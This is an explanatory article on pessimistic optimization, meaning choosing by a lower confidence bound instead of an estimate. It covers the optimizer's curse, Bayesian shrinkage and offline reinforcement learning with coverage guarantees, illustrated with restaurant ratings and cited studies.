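# Pessimistic optimization: choosing by a lower bound on a proxy instead of its estimate

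## What does it mean to optimize a lower bound instead of an estimate?

Pessimistic optimization chooses among options of uncertain value by working out how bad each one could plausibly be, given the evidence, and taking the one whose bad case is best. An ordinary optimizer takes the option with the highest estimated value. Some websites rank user-rated items pessimistically. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to act for reward, use the same idea when a system has to learn from old records, and some developers have tried it on language models that learn from an automated score.

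*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) illustrates the problem with two restaurants. One has an average rating of 5.0 from 5 reviews, the other an average of 4.8 from 1,000 reviews. An optimizer that uses only averages picks the first. Most diners would at least hesitate, because it is much easier to please five customers than a thousand.

Some arithmetic makes the hesitation precise. Suppose that single reviews of a restaurant scatter around its long-run average by about 1 point. An average over many reviews scatters less, because lucky and unlucky evenings partly cancel, and the typical error of an average of n such reviews is 1/√n. Statisticians call this typical error the standard error. It comes to 0.45 points for the first restaurant and 0.03 for the second. Now subtract two standard errors from each average, and for comparison add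 two as well:

| | Average | Reviews | Standard error | Average minus 2 standard errors | Average plus 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First restaurant | 5.0 | 5 | 0.45 | 4.11 | 5.89 (the scale stops at 5) |
| Second restaurant | 4.8 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 4.74 | 4.86 |

The second restaurant is well ahead after the subtraction. The multiplier 2 is the penalty strength, written λ, and the second restaurant is ahead for any λ above about 0.48.

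The example has to assume the 1-point scatter because five identical scores show none. A standard error computed from those five reviews would be zero, so the penalty would vanish even though it is most needed when there are few reviews. *Ranking Items With Star Ratings*, a note on Evan Miller's website, avoids this by adding one imaginary review at every star level before computing anything. Under that formula, which subtracts 1.65 standard errors, the five perfect reviews have a lower bound of 3.30, while a thousand reviews split into 800 fives and 200 fours have a lower bound of 4.77.

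### The terms

The diner's true objective is a good dinner, but nobody can know in advance how good a dinner will be. The average rating is a proxy, a measurable score that the diner optimizes instead. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law has several variants, only some of which involve statistical noise.

The restaurant's average rating so far estimates its long-run average, the one it would settle at after very many reviews. The range from two standard errors below the estimate to two above it is a confidence interval. If errors follow a bell curve, an interval built this way contains the long-run average about 95 percent of the time, and the long-run average falls below the interval's lower end roughly one time in 44. That lower end is a lower confidence bound, or LCB.

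More reviews would narrow the band, so the standard error measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More reviews would not reduce the kitchen's variation from night to night. The standard error also doesn't measure whether reviewers like the same food as the diner. An LCB on the average rating therefore guards against a thin sample of reviews, but it guards against a bad dinner only to the extent that ratings predict how good the dinner will be.

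Three selection rules differ only in which column of the table they maximize. Greedy selection takes the option with the highest estimate, which is the same as setting λ to zero. Pessimism takes the option with the highest lower bound, and optimism takes the one with the highest upper bound. The regret of a choice is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. If the first restaurant's true long-run average is 4.3 and the second's is 4.8, the greedy diner has a regret of 0.5 and the pessimist has none. If the first restaurant's true average is 5.0 and the second's is still 4.8, the pessimist has a regret of 0.2.

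Greedy selection picks the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this option is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high.

More data does not always help greedy selection. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options whose true values are 1 and 0. The record holds many noisy readings of the good option and only one of the bad option, each with a typical error of 1. Adding more readings of the good option does not make the single reading of the bad one more accurate, so greedy selection still picks the bad option at least 7.5 percent of the time.

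### Three forms of pessimism

The plainest form of pessimism is the one in the table, an estimate minus a penalty:

LCB = estimate − λ × uncertainty

In *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, Miller (2009) recommends that web programmers rank items by a lower bound on the share of positive ratings, using the confidence interval Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. Sorting by the share itself puts an item with 2 positive ratings and no negative ones above an item with 100 positive and 1 negative, because 100 percent beats 99. The lower ends of their 95 percent intervals are about 0.34 and 0.95, so sorting by those reverses the order. Miller reports that Reddit, Yelp and Digg have since adopted the method.

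In the two-option case above, one way to choose λ is to use Chen and colleagues' penalty. For an option with n readings, the penalty is √(2 log(4A/δ)/n), where A is the number of options and δ is the chance of failure that the chooser will accept. The standard error here is 1/√n, so λ = √(2 log(4A/δ)), or about 2.96 for two options and a δ of 0.1. With this λ and 10,000 readings of the good option, the bad one can win only if its single reading is about 4 or higher, which happens less than once in 20,000 tries. λ rises slowly with the number of options, because a bad option is more likely to come out on top by luck when there are more of them.

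The penalty requires a measure of uncertainty, and a neural network has no simple count of reviews to divide by. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same task, called an ensemble, and score each option by the lowest value any of them gives it. With two networks, this minimum always equals the mean minus one standard deviation, even though the rule has no explicit penalty or λ. For example, if the networks value an option at 4 and 5, the mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, and subtracting one from the other gives 4. *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (2019) uses this identity to show that two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, were already applying an approximate lower confidence bound, since both take the smaller of two value estimates.

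For larger ensembles the relation holds on average. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (2021) treats the networks' estimates as draws from a bell curve and concludes that taking their minimum is roughly the same as subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, where the multiple depends on the number of networks. On average, the lowest of 10 draws is about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below. The number of networks therefore sets the degree of pessimism, as λ does, but moving from mild to severe pessimism this way takes many networks.

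In the most general form, an option's score is the lowest value it has under any model of the world that is consistent with the evidence. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) describes a version for policies, which are rules that specify what to do in each situation. The procedure starts with a large family of candidate value functions, each a guess at how much reward the policy will go on to collect from any situation and action. It discards the candidates that fit the recorded data worse than a set tolerance, then scores the policy by the lowest value that any remaining candidate gives it.

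The lowest value among the remaining functions is a lower bound on the true value if the family contains the true value function and the tolerance is loose enough that sampling noise does not eliminate it. The true function is then among those remaining, so the lowest value cannot lie above the true one. If either condition fails, the "worst case" can be higher than the true value.

### Why a penalty and a worst case can be the same rule

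If we treat every long-run average within two standard errors of the first restaurant's estimate of 5.0 as plausible, the lowest plausible average is 4.11, which is the estimate minus the penalty. Subtracting the penalty gives the same result as finding the lowest value in the set of plausible averages because the penalty is the distance from the set's center to its lowest point. A larger λ therefore corresponds to a larger set.

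The same thing happens when uncertainty about one model affects many options at once. Let a list of features x describe each option, let its value be the weighted sum w·x, and suppose the data pin the weights w down only to within a distance λ of an estimate ŵ. To make a given option look as bad as possible, shift the weights the full distance λ in the direction opposite to x. The value then falls by λ times the length of x:

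lowest value of w·x = ŵ·x − λ‖x‖

The shift from the estimate to the lower bound depends on the option, so the rule evaluates each option under the model that is worst for it instead of using one pessimistic model for all of them.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the equivalence to sequential decisions. Planning against the worst reward function in a set around a nominal one is the same optimization problem as planning with the nominal rewards plus a penalty on the policy. Computing a penalty usually takes less work than searching a set. Anyone who picks a penalty has also implicitly chosen which models count as plausible, and the set makes that choice explicit.

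A penalty matches the worst case over a set exactly only when the set and the penalty have compatible shapes. *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization* (2014) shows this for regression, which fits a formula to data by minimizing a loss. For some ways of measuring the loss and the disturbance to the data, the worst-case loss always equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty. For others, the penalized loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a penalty can be more pessimistic than the set it replaces.

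Jiang and Xie's version can also replace its hard cutoff with a penalty, but the penalty applies to the models. The procedure searches for a value function that gives the policy a low value and penalizes each candidate for fitting the data poorly, so a pessimistic candidate affects the result only if it is reasonably consistent with the data.

### Exploring and choosing once

Optimism is the standard advice for a learner that can try things and see what happens. Suppose a diner will eat out every week for years. The optimist starts with the first restaurant because its upper bound is higher. If its true average is 4.3, each visit is half a point worse than a visit to the second, and after about twenty visits the new ratings will typically have lowered its upper bound below the second's 4.86. The optimist then switches to the second restaurant, having lost about ten points in all. A diner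 who follows the pessimistic rule never visits the first restaurant, and so would not find out if its true average were 4.95.

Choosing an overrated option produces new readings of it, which correct the overestimate, whereas passing over an underrated option produces no readings that could correct the underestimate. Chen and colleagues prove that for the classic optimistic algorithm, which adds a shrinking bonus to each option's average, total expected regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so regret per round goes to zero.

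The case for optimism depends on having further rounds. Someone with a single evening in town who chooses a restaurant because of an overestimate gets a bad dinner and has no later visit on which to use what it taught them. Cief and colleagues justify pessimism in systems that learn from logged data on the grounds that "we have only one shot". Learning a policy from a fixed record, with no new trials, is known as offline reinforcement learning. Jiang and Xie point to clinical trials and online education, where a learner that still knows little would be experimenting on real patients and students. They describe optimism as pushing a learner away from the data it has, and pessimism as keeping it close to them.

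Having to make a single irrevocable choice is a reason for pessimism, but not a conclusive one. Someone who has a reliable idea of how restaurants score in general, and cares only about the average outcome, could instead move each estimate toward that general level, moving it further when there is less evidence, and then choose the restaurant with the highest adjusted estimate. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind. The case for a lower bound is stronger without such background knowledge, or when a bad outcome hurts more than an equally large good one helps.

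The choice of λ affects both how much of the error from selection a lower bound removes and how many good options it passes over because there is little evidence for them. Five lucky reviews can mislead the diner when λ is zero, while a high enough λ means the diner never tries a new restaurant.

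## Does pessimism remove the optimizer's curse or only shrink it?

A lower bound can keep the optimizer from reporting too high a value for the option it picks and from picking the wrong option. Whether a given penalty is large enough to prevent either mistake depends mostly on how many options the optimizer compared. The penalty changes the choice only if some options are more uncertain than others.

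### How large the curse is

Smith and Winkler begin with three options, each with a true value of 0. An analyst makes an unbiased estimate of each, with independent errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who chooses that option and reports its estimate overstates its value by 0.85 on average. With 10 options the average overstatement is 1.54. The same calculation gives 2.51 for 100 options and 3.24 for 1,000. The overstatement keeps growing, but more and more slowly, because very large errors are rare.

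The optimizer's curse doesn't depend on the options being equally good or on normal distributions. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and the winner's true value is at most the best option's true value. The winner's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. Because the estimates are unbiased, the best option's difference averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

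Real differences between the options reduce the curse, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the three options are truly worth −1, 0 and 1, greedy selection finds the best one 73 percent of the time, and the 2006 paper put the average overstatement at 0.22. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) changed that figure to 0.54, citing an error in the simulation. If the options are worth −2, 0 and 2, greedy selection is right 92 percent of the time, but the winner's estimate is still 0.21 too high on average. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

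Errors that affect all the options alike do less harm. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there. If the guess is too high, every plan looks too good, but the ranking changes less than it would if each plan had its own error. In their simplest illustration, two equal options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the winner's estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the errors always go the same way, the average overstatement is zero.

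### Equal uncertainty: a new number for the same choice

Suppose the analyst now ranks the options by their lower bounds. Every estimate has the same standard error, so the penalty lowers every score by the same amount, and pessimism picks the same option as greedy selection. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) makes the same point about systems that learn from logged data. Only the value the analyst reports changes, and it can still be too high.

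A common choice is the one-sided 95 percent bound, which subtracts 1.645 standard errors. For an option that the analyst picked before seeing any estimates, this bound lies above the true value only 5 percent of the time. For the winner of a search the figures are very different. In the table, every option is truly worth 0:

| Options | Winner's average estimate | Winner's average 95% bound (λ = 1.645) | How often that bound is too high | λ needed for all bounds to hold together |
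|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.80 | 14% | 2.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.11 | 40% | 2.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.86 | 99% | 3.29 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.60 | almost always | 3.89 |

Among 100 options, the ordinary bound still overstates the winner by 0.86 on average. The winner's bound is too high unless all 100 estimates fall below 1.645, which has a probability of about 0.6 percent. The 95 percent guarantee applies to each option separately, and the search almost always picks an option for which it failed.

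The last column shows the standard fix. To be 95 percent sure that all 100 bounds hold at once, the analyst splits the 5 percent chance of failure equally among the options, which leaves 0.05 percent for each and requires a λ of 3.29. The winner's bound then averages −0.78. If every bound holds, the winner's bound holds too, whichever option wins, so picking the winner no longer weakens the guarantee. The drawback is that the bound is less informative, since it will usually be well below the true value of 0.

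### Unequal uncertainty: the penalty has to grow with the search

A lower bound can improve the choice itself when the options differ in how well the analyst knows them. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the analyst knows this for certain. There are also N untested options, all truly worth 0, and each has an estimate with an error of 1. Choosing any of the untested options is a mistake with a regret of 1. The certain option has no uncertainty and so no penalty, which means that an untested option wins only if its estimate is higher than 1 + λ. The chance that at least one of them gets that lucky is:

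| Untested options (N) | Greedy selection (λ = 0) | λ = 2 | λ = √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 1.3% | 0.8% (λ = 2.15) |
| 100 | almost 100% | 13% | 0.3% (λ = 3.03) |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 74% | 0.1% (λ = 3.72) |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.06% (λ = 4.29) |

Greedy selection already does badly with ten untested options. With λ = 2, the analyst is fairly safe with ten options, chooses wrongly about one time in eight with a hundred, and does no better than greedy selection with ten thousand. Each estimate has only about a 1 in 740 chance of being more than 3 standard errors too high, but a search over 10,000 options will typically turn up thirteen or fourteen such estimates.

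The formula in the last column comes from how quickly the tails of a bell curve shrink. The chance that an estimate is more than t standard errors too high is less than e^(−t²/2), so the expected number of such estimates among N options is less than N × e^(−t²/2). This bound equals 1 when t = √(2 ln N). A penalty of that many standard errors roughly cancels the largest overestimate, and the certain option's lead of 1 offsets most of the remainder. Chen and colleagues' penalty, described earlier, contains the logarithm of the number of options for the same reason.

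So a λ that works well in a small search can be too small for a large one. The required λ grows slowly, since √(2 ln N) rises only from 3.03 to 5.26 as N goes from a hundred options to a million. The formula is too cautious when the errors are correlated, as they are for near-copies of one option, because a thousand near-copies do not give the search a thousand separate chances to find a lucky error. The harder practical problem is that N has to include every option the optimizer considered, and an optimizer that adjusts a continuous setting step by step has no list to count.

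A penalty this large also blocks real improvements. With 10,000 options and λ = 4.29, an untested option truly worth 3 would beat the certain option only about 1 percent of the time.

### The Bayesian alternative

The Bayesian adjustment that Smith and Winkler recommend works without a penalty. Suppose the true values of comparable options scatter around a typical value m with a standard deviation of τ, and each estimate has an error of s. This description of what to expect before seeing the estimates is the prior. The analyst then moves every estimate toward m:

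adjusted estimate = m + w × (estimate − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is mostly noise. The adjusted estimate is the posterior mean, the average true value of options that would produce such an estimate.

Suppose 100 options have true values scattered around 0, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 3.55. Here w is one half, so the winner's adjusted estimate averages 1.77, and so does its true value. On average, the raw estimate overstates the winner by 1.77, while the adjusted estimate doesn't overstate it. The adjusted estimates already reflect everything the analyst has seen, and the choice depends only on those estimates, so it adds no information about the true values. The adjustment therefore doesn't have to change with the number of options,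 whereas λ does.

If the prior is right, subtracting a penalty after adjusting for it makes the estimate worse. In this example, the remaining uncertainty about each option after the adjustment is 0.71, and a 95 percent lower bound would put the winner at 0.61 on average, 1.16 below its true value. The penalty can also worsen the choice when uncertainties differ. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) compared choosing by a lower bound with choosing greedily by the estimate on many simulated problems drawn from the prior, and the greedy rule did better on average. The design favored the greedy rule because the learner's prior was correct by construction.

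Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian cure by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions that it requires. In the earlier example, the certain option is worth 1 and the 100 untested options are worth 0. If the analyst wrongly believes that the untested options' true values have a standard deviation of 1, the weight is again one half, so any untested option with an estimate above 2 looks better than the certain one. This leads the analyst to choose an untested option 90 percent of the time. On average, the analyst expects the best-looking untested option to be worth 1.25, but it is worth 0. A lower bound on the raw estimates with λ = 3.03 leads to the same mistake 0.3 percent of the time. The lower bound does better here because it assumes nothing about how good untested options usually are.

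A prior can also be wrong in the other direction. Suppose the 100 true values scatter around 3 but the analyst assumes they scatter around 0, with the standard deviations as before. The winner is worth 4.77 on average, its raw estimate is 6.55, and its adjusted estimate is 3.27. The adjustment replaces an overstatement of 1.77 with an understatement of 1.50. If all the options are equally uncertain, the ranking stays the same because every estimate shrinks by the same rule. If some are more uncertain than others, a wrong m pulls the more uncertain estimates further toward the wrong value and can change which option wins.

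When there are many comparable options, an analyst can infer much of the prior from their estimates. If 100 options are all worth 0, their estimates will have a standard deviation of about 1, which is what the errors alone would produce. An analyst who notices this will conclude that the options barely differ and will shrink every estimate almost to the common average. This works less well when there are few options, or when the one that matters is unlike the rest.

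In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025), Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta argue that Bayesian corrections are especially sensitive to the choice of prior when the same online experiment is used both to pick a winner and to measure it. Their method adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment, so that unusual results are pulled toward the average less than ordinary ones. In simulations from a 2026 version of the paper, plain shrinkage was the best method when its prior was correct, but it got steadily worse as the true average effect moved away from the assumed one. The hybrid beat the raw estimates at every prior mean they tried, though plain shrinkage was still better when the true average was small.

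### A simulated online shop

Researchers on recommender systems have compared a fitted prior with a lower bound in a simulated online shop, where they could look up the true probability that a visitor would click on a product. They trained a model to predict clicks from the records of a shop that recommended products in proportion to how often the visitor had viewed them. The model already included Bayesian shrinkage, and the researchers set its strength by checking predictions on a held-out fifth of the records.

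The model was still subject to the curse. With 250 products and no random recommendations in the records, showing each visitor the product with the highest estimate produced a true click rate of 1.6 percent, which the model overestimated by a factor of 3.25. Ranking by a lower bound from the same model removed the average overestimate and raised the click rate by 28 percent, to about 2 percent. The model's predictions were slightly too low on average over the records, so checking them against the records would not have revealed the problem.

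The held-out records were probably a poor guide to the right amount of shrinkage. They came from the same shop as the training records, so they mostly tested estimates for products the shop often showed, while the overestimates that win a search tend to be for products it rarely showed.

The results also match the arithmetic for equal uncertainty. When the shop had recommended products at random, so that the records covered all of them about equally well, the lower bound still reduced the overestimate but had no significant effect on clicks. A heavy enough penalty could always bring the average overestimate to zero or below, with no guarantee of more clicks. The tests used catalogues of 10 to 250 products, and the researchers point out that real catalogues can contain hundreds of thousands.

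### Correcting the estimate after the choice

An analyst who only wants an accurate estimate of the winner's value doesn't need a penalty. The simplest method is to hold out some data, choose using the rest, and evaluate the winner on the held-out data. The luck that made the option win doesn't carry over to new data. But the choice rests on less data and may be worse.

Cross-validation reduces the waste by rotating which part of the data is held out. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) proposes a formula that needs no held-out data. It estimates how much of a decision's apparent performance comes from fitting the decision to noise in the sample, and subtracts that amount. The formula generalizes the Akaike information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models, which subtracts one unit from a model's fit for each adjustable parameter.

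They tested the formula on a portfolio of 40 assets, with 100 observations. They chose the portfolio pessimistically, by minimizing the worst-case risk over all probability distributions within some distance of the observed data, and needed to decide how large to make that distance. The sample average can't be used to set it, because the portfolio that looks best on the sample is always the one chosen with no pessimism. Five-fold cross-validation overestimated the risk because each round chose a portfolio using only 80 observations. The formula tracked the true risk closely enough to find the best distance. Leave-one-out cross-validation performed about as well but required solving 100 extra optimization problems. The formula's main limitation is that, unlike cross-validation, it needs a mathematical description of the cost and the decision rule.

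Evaluating a policy with a second model is a poor substitute for measuring fresh outcomes. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated the gain from a data-driven policy. Of these, 53 used a model to predict what would have happened under the new policy, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the policy. They then simulated matching refugees to cities, designing the simulation so that no policy could do better than random assignment. The usual method still reported employment gains of around 60 percent, within the 22 to 75 percent range claimed in published work on refugee matching.

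Training one model to choose the policy and another, on separate data, to evaluate it can still overstate the policy's gains. If both models are too simple, or both smooth over the data in the same way, the second can repeat the errors that made the policy look good in the first. Bastani and colleagues recommend evaluating the policy with only real outcomes where feasible, by taking the cases in which past decisions happened to agree with the new policy and reweighting them to represent everyone. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains from refugee matching are false. One of the teams that reported those gains has begun to produce estimates from real outcomes, and Bastani and colleagues call the preliminary results promising.

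All these corrections lower the estimate without changing which policy is chosen, so a bad policy remains bad. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, therefore proposes that the optimizer take the later evaluation into account when it chooses. Their method weighs a policy's expected improvement over existing practice against its expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. A z-score above λ means that the lower bound at that λ is above zero, so the policy with the highest z-score is the one whose improvement stays positive under the largest penalty.

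They prove that this policy stays close to existing practice and makes a small improvement that the evaluation can confirm. Any further gain in the expected outcome lowers the statistical significance. The policy with the highest expected outcome can have very low statistical significance, and its z-score can even fall toward zero as the number of people in the data grows, though only under conditions they describe as somewhat pathological. In their simulations, the method found statistically significant improvements in cases where ordinary optimization did not.

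Ben-Haim reaches a similar ratio without assuming any probabilities. He asks the decision maker to name the lowest acceptable value, then picks the option that would still reach it under the largest errors. If a diner insists on a long-run average of at least 4.5, the restaurant with five perfect reviews is 1.1 standard errors above that level and the one with a thousand reviews is 9.5 above it, so the rule picks the second. The rule needs no prior or λ, but its choice can depend on the level the diner names. At 4.9, it picks the first restaurant, because only that one's estimate is high enough.

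## Why can a pessimist learn from data that cover only good options?

Records of past decisions usually measure a few options well and the rest badly. For example, doctors mostly prescribe treatments they trust, and shops mostly show products that sell. Greedy selection does poorly on such data, as the earlier examples showed. But a pessimist's regret has an upper bound that depends only on how well the data measure the best option, and the proof takes four lines.

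### The proof

Each option has a margin b, which is its penalty, and we assume that its true value lies within b of its estimate. In the table, b is the best option's margin.

| Step | Why it holds |
|---|---|
| Value of the best option ≤ its estimate + b | Its value lies within b of its estimate |
| = its lower bound + 2b | The lower bound is the estimate minus b |
| ≤ the chosen option's lower bound + 2b | The chosen option has the highest lower bound |
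| ≤ the chosen option's value + 2b | A valid lower bound is never above the true value |

The regret is therefore at most 2b. The other options' margins do not appear in the result, however large they are.

Suppose there are 100 options, each reading has noise with a variance of 1, and the analyst accepts a 1 percent chance of failure. The proof can fail in 101 ways, because any of the 100 lower bounds may be too high, or the best option's estimate may be too low by more than b. Splitting the 1 percent equally gives each of these a chance of 1 in 10,100. By the bell-curve formula used earlier, the margin must then be √(2 ln 10,100), or 4.29, standard errors. With 10,000 readings of the best option, b is 4.29/100, or about 0.043, and the regret is at most about 0.09. This limit would be the same even if the other 99 options had only one reading each, with margins of 4.29. Chen and colleagues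 use a slightly larger constant in their version of the proof, which makes b 0.046.

The same steps work with any other option in place of the best one, so a pessimist can do well if the data include many readings of some good option. If the best option is worth 1 but has a single reading, its margin of 4.29 makes the guarantee relative to it useless. But if another option is worth 0.9 and has 10,000 readings, the pessimist's choice is worth at most 0.09 less than that option, so the regret is at most 0.19.

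### Overestimates cost more than underestimates

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a more general result about choosing by any proxy. For any one option, the regret is at most the sum of three amounts: how far that option falls short of the best one, how much the proxy underestimates it, and the largest overestimate the proxy makes of any option. The regret is therefore small when at least one good option is not underestimated by much and no option, good or bad, is overestimated by much.

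Subtracting a penalty makes the underestimates larger and the overestimates smaller. Suppose that the optimizer subtracts a share α of each option's margin, so that α = 0 is greedy selection and α = 1 is the full lower bound. In the example with 100 options, where the best one has 10,000 readings and the others have one each, the limits are:

| α | Largest underestimate of the best option | Largest overestimate of any option | Limit on regret |
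|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.29 | 4.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 2.15 | 2.21 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

These are worst cases, and greedy selection can do much better than its limit. Buckman and colleagues argue that in practice it often won't, because most real tasks have a huge number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and the data are too sparse to measure most policies. A greedy search will probably find a policy that it badly overestimates, and that policy will probably be bad. The argument is weaker where good policies are common or where the data came from trying everything. The limit is always lowest at α = 1, but Buckman and colleagues say that the best α generally lies between 0 and 1.

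### Measuring coverage

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which greedy selection fails even though nearly all the data come from the best option. The best option always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1/4.

Suppose the record has 990 readings of the best option and one reading of each of ten others. The chance that at least one of the ten paid 1 is 94 percent. That option's average is then 1, so greedy selection picks it. The expected regret of greedy selection is 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25, and more readings of the best option would not lower it. The penalty that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, at a 1 percent failure rate, is 1.96 for an option with one reading and 0.06 for the best option. An option whose single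 reading was 1 therefore has a lower bound of −0.96, while the best option's is 0.44, so the pessimist picks the best option.

They measure coverage with a number, C\*. For a single choice, C\* is 1 divided by the share of the data that shows the best option. It is 1.01 in the example above, and it would be 100 if only one reading in a hundred were of the best option. A record has single-policy coverage if C\* is finite, meaning that the data include what the best policy does. Earlier analyses of offline learning often required coverage of all policies. By that measure, the record in the example scores 1,000, because each of the ten other options makes up only a thousandth of it.

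A record of N readings contains about N/C\* readings of the best option. Its margin therefore shrinks in proportion to √(C\*/N), and reaching a regret of ε takes roughly C\*/ε² readings. The pessimist doesn't have to know C\* to get this result.

### Decisions in sequence

When one decision leads to another, an overestimate can spread. As before, a policy's value function gives the reward the policy will go on to collect from each situation, or state. The Bellman backup calculates this function recursively, setting the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the average value of the state it leads to. If the learner overestimates a state's value, the backup also raises the value of every action that leads there.

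For example, suppose a learner must first choose A, which leads to state X, or B, which leads to state Y. X has one action, worth 0.6, with 10,000 readings. Y has 20 actions, each worth 0.25, with a single reading of 0 or 1 for each. At least one of those 20 readings is almost certainly 1, so a greedy learner values Y at 1 and chooses B, even if it knows exactly where A and B lead. It then gets 0.25 on average instead of 0.6.

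Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prevent this with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It starts at the last step and works backward:

1. Estimate the backup for every state and action from the data.
2. Subtract a penalty, Γ, large enough that with high probability no estimated backup is wrong by more than its penalty.
3. Raise any negative result to 0, and cap the result at the most reward that is still possible.
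4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when calculating the step before.

With Rashidinejad and colleagues' penalty, every action in Y has a value of 0 and the action in X has a value of about 0.58, so the learner chooses A.

Jin and colleagues prove that the regret of a learner of this general kind, pessimistic or not, is the sum of three terms:

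- **Spurious correlation** is the total overestimate along the path that the learned policy takes. It is the optimizer's curse accumulated over many steps: the learner derives its policy and its estimates from the same data, so the policy tends to go where the errors are flattering.
- **Intrinsic uncertainty** is the total underestimate along the path that the best policy would take.
- **Optimization error** is how much better the best policy's actions look than the learner's actions, according to the learner's own estimates. It is never above zero if the learner always takes the action with the highest estimate.

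When the penalties are valid, pessimism removes the spurious correlation because it leaves no overestimates to add up. The intrinsic uncertainty remains, but it is at most 2Γ at each step along the best policy's path. For a single decision, this is the 2b of the earlier proof. Jin and colleagues also show that no method can eliminate intrinsic uncertainty. In environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their algorithm's worst-case regret is the lowest possible, up to factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

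For sequences of decisions, C\* is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy takes that action in that state to how often the pair appears in the data. Chen and colleagues calculate how much data the pessimist needs in terms of C\*. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and 100 actions, and the learner looks about 10 steps ahead and can collect a total reward of at most 10. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, about a million readings times C\* are enough to find a policy whose total reward is within 1 of the best policy's. The environment has 100 million transition probabilities, far too many to estimate from a million readings, so the learner can find a good policy without knowing how most of the environment works.

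### Between copying and searching

If the data come from an expert, the simplest method is imitation, which copies the recorded behavior. Imitation gets worse as other behavior is mixed in. Buckman and colleagues consider a few expert runs mixed with many runs of random actions. An imitator copies the mixture, while a pessimist that measures uncertainty still behaves much like the expert because it also uses the rewards.

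The penalty strength λ determines where a lower-bound rule falls between greedy selection and imitation. If λ is extremely large, the estimates hardly matter and the rule picks the option with the most readings. Buckman and colleagues also study a cruder penalty that depends on distance from the recorded behavior and ignores how much data there is. A learner with this penalty is not guaranteed to find the best policy, even with unlimited data.

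Rashidinejad and colleagues show that when the right choice depends on which of S situations arises, the regret of a lower-bound rule is at most about √(S(C\* − 1)/N) + S/N, again leaving aside constants and logarithms. For 10 situations and 10,000 readings, this is 0.001 if the record is pure expert behavior (C\* = 1) and 0.033 if the expert's choices make up half of it (C\* = 2). Ten times more data divides the bound by ten for the pure expert record, but only by about three for the mixed one. Learning from an expert is faster because the rule can go wrong only in situations where the expert's choice never appears in the record. The same rule achieves both rates without needing the type of record as an input, and no method has a substantially better worst case.

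That optimality holds only when there are at least two situations. With only one, picking the most frequent option is better if the best option makes up more than half the record. If the best option's share is 80 percent, the chance that it isn't the most frequent in 100 readings is less than one in a billion, whereas the lower-bound rule's guarantee improves only with the square root of the number of readings. But picking the most frequent option can fail completely once the best option's share falls below half. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single penalty strength is best in both cases. For a single choice, greedy and optimistic rules can also be worst-case optimal.

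### Tighter bounds

Because the guarantee is twice the best option's margin, any method that narrows the margin while keeping it valid improves the guarantee. One way is to base the margin on the variance of the next state's value instead of its full possible range. If the next states are all worth about 5, give or take 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 10, the main part of the penalty can be about 20 times smaller. For a learner that looks 10 steps ahead, using the variance reduces the amount of data the proofs require about a hundredfold, from the requirement in Rashidinejad and colleagues to that in Chen and colleagues.

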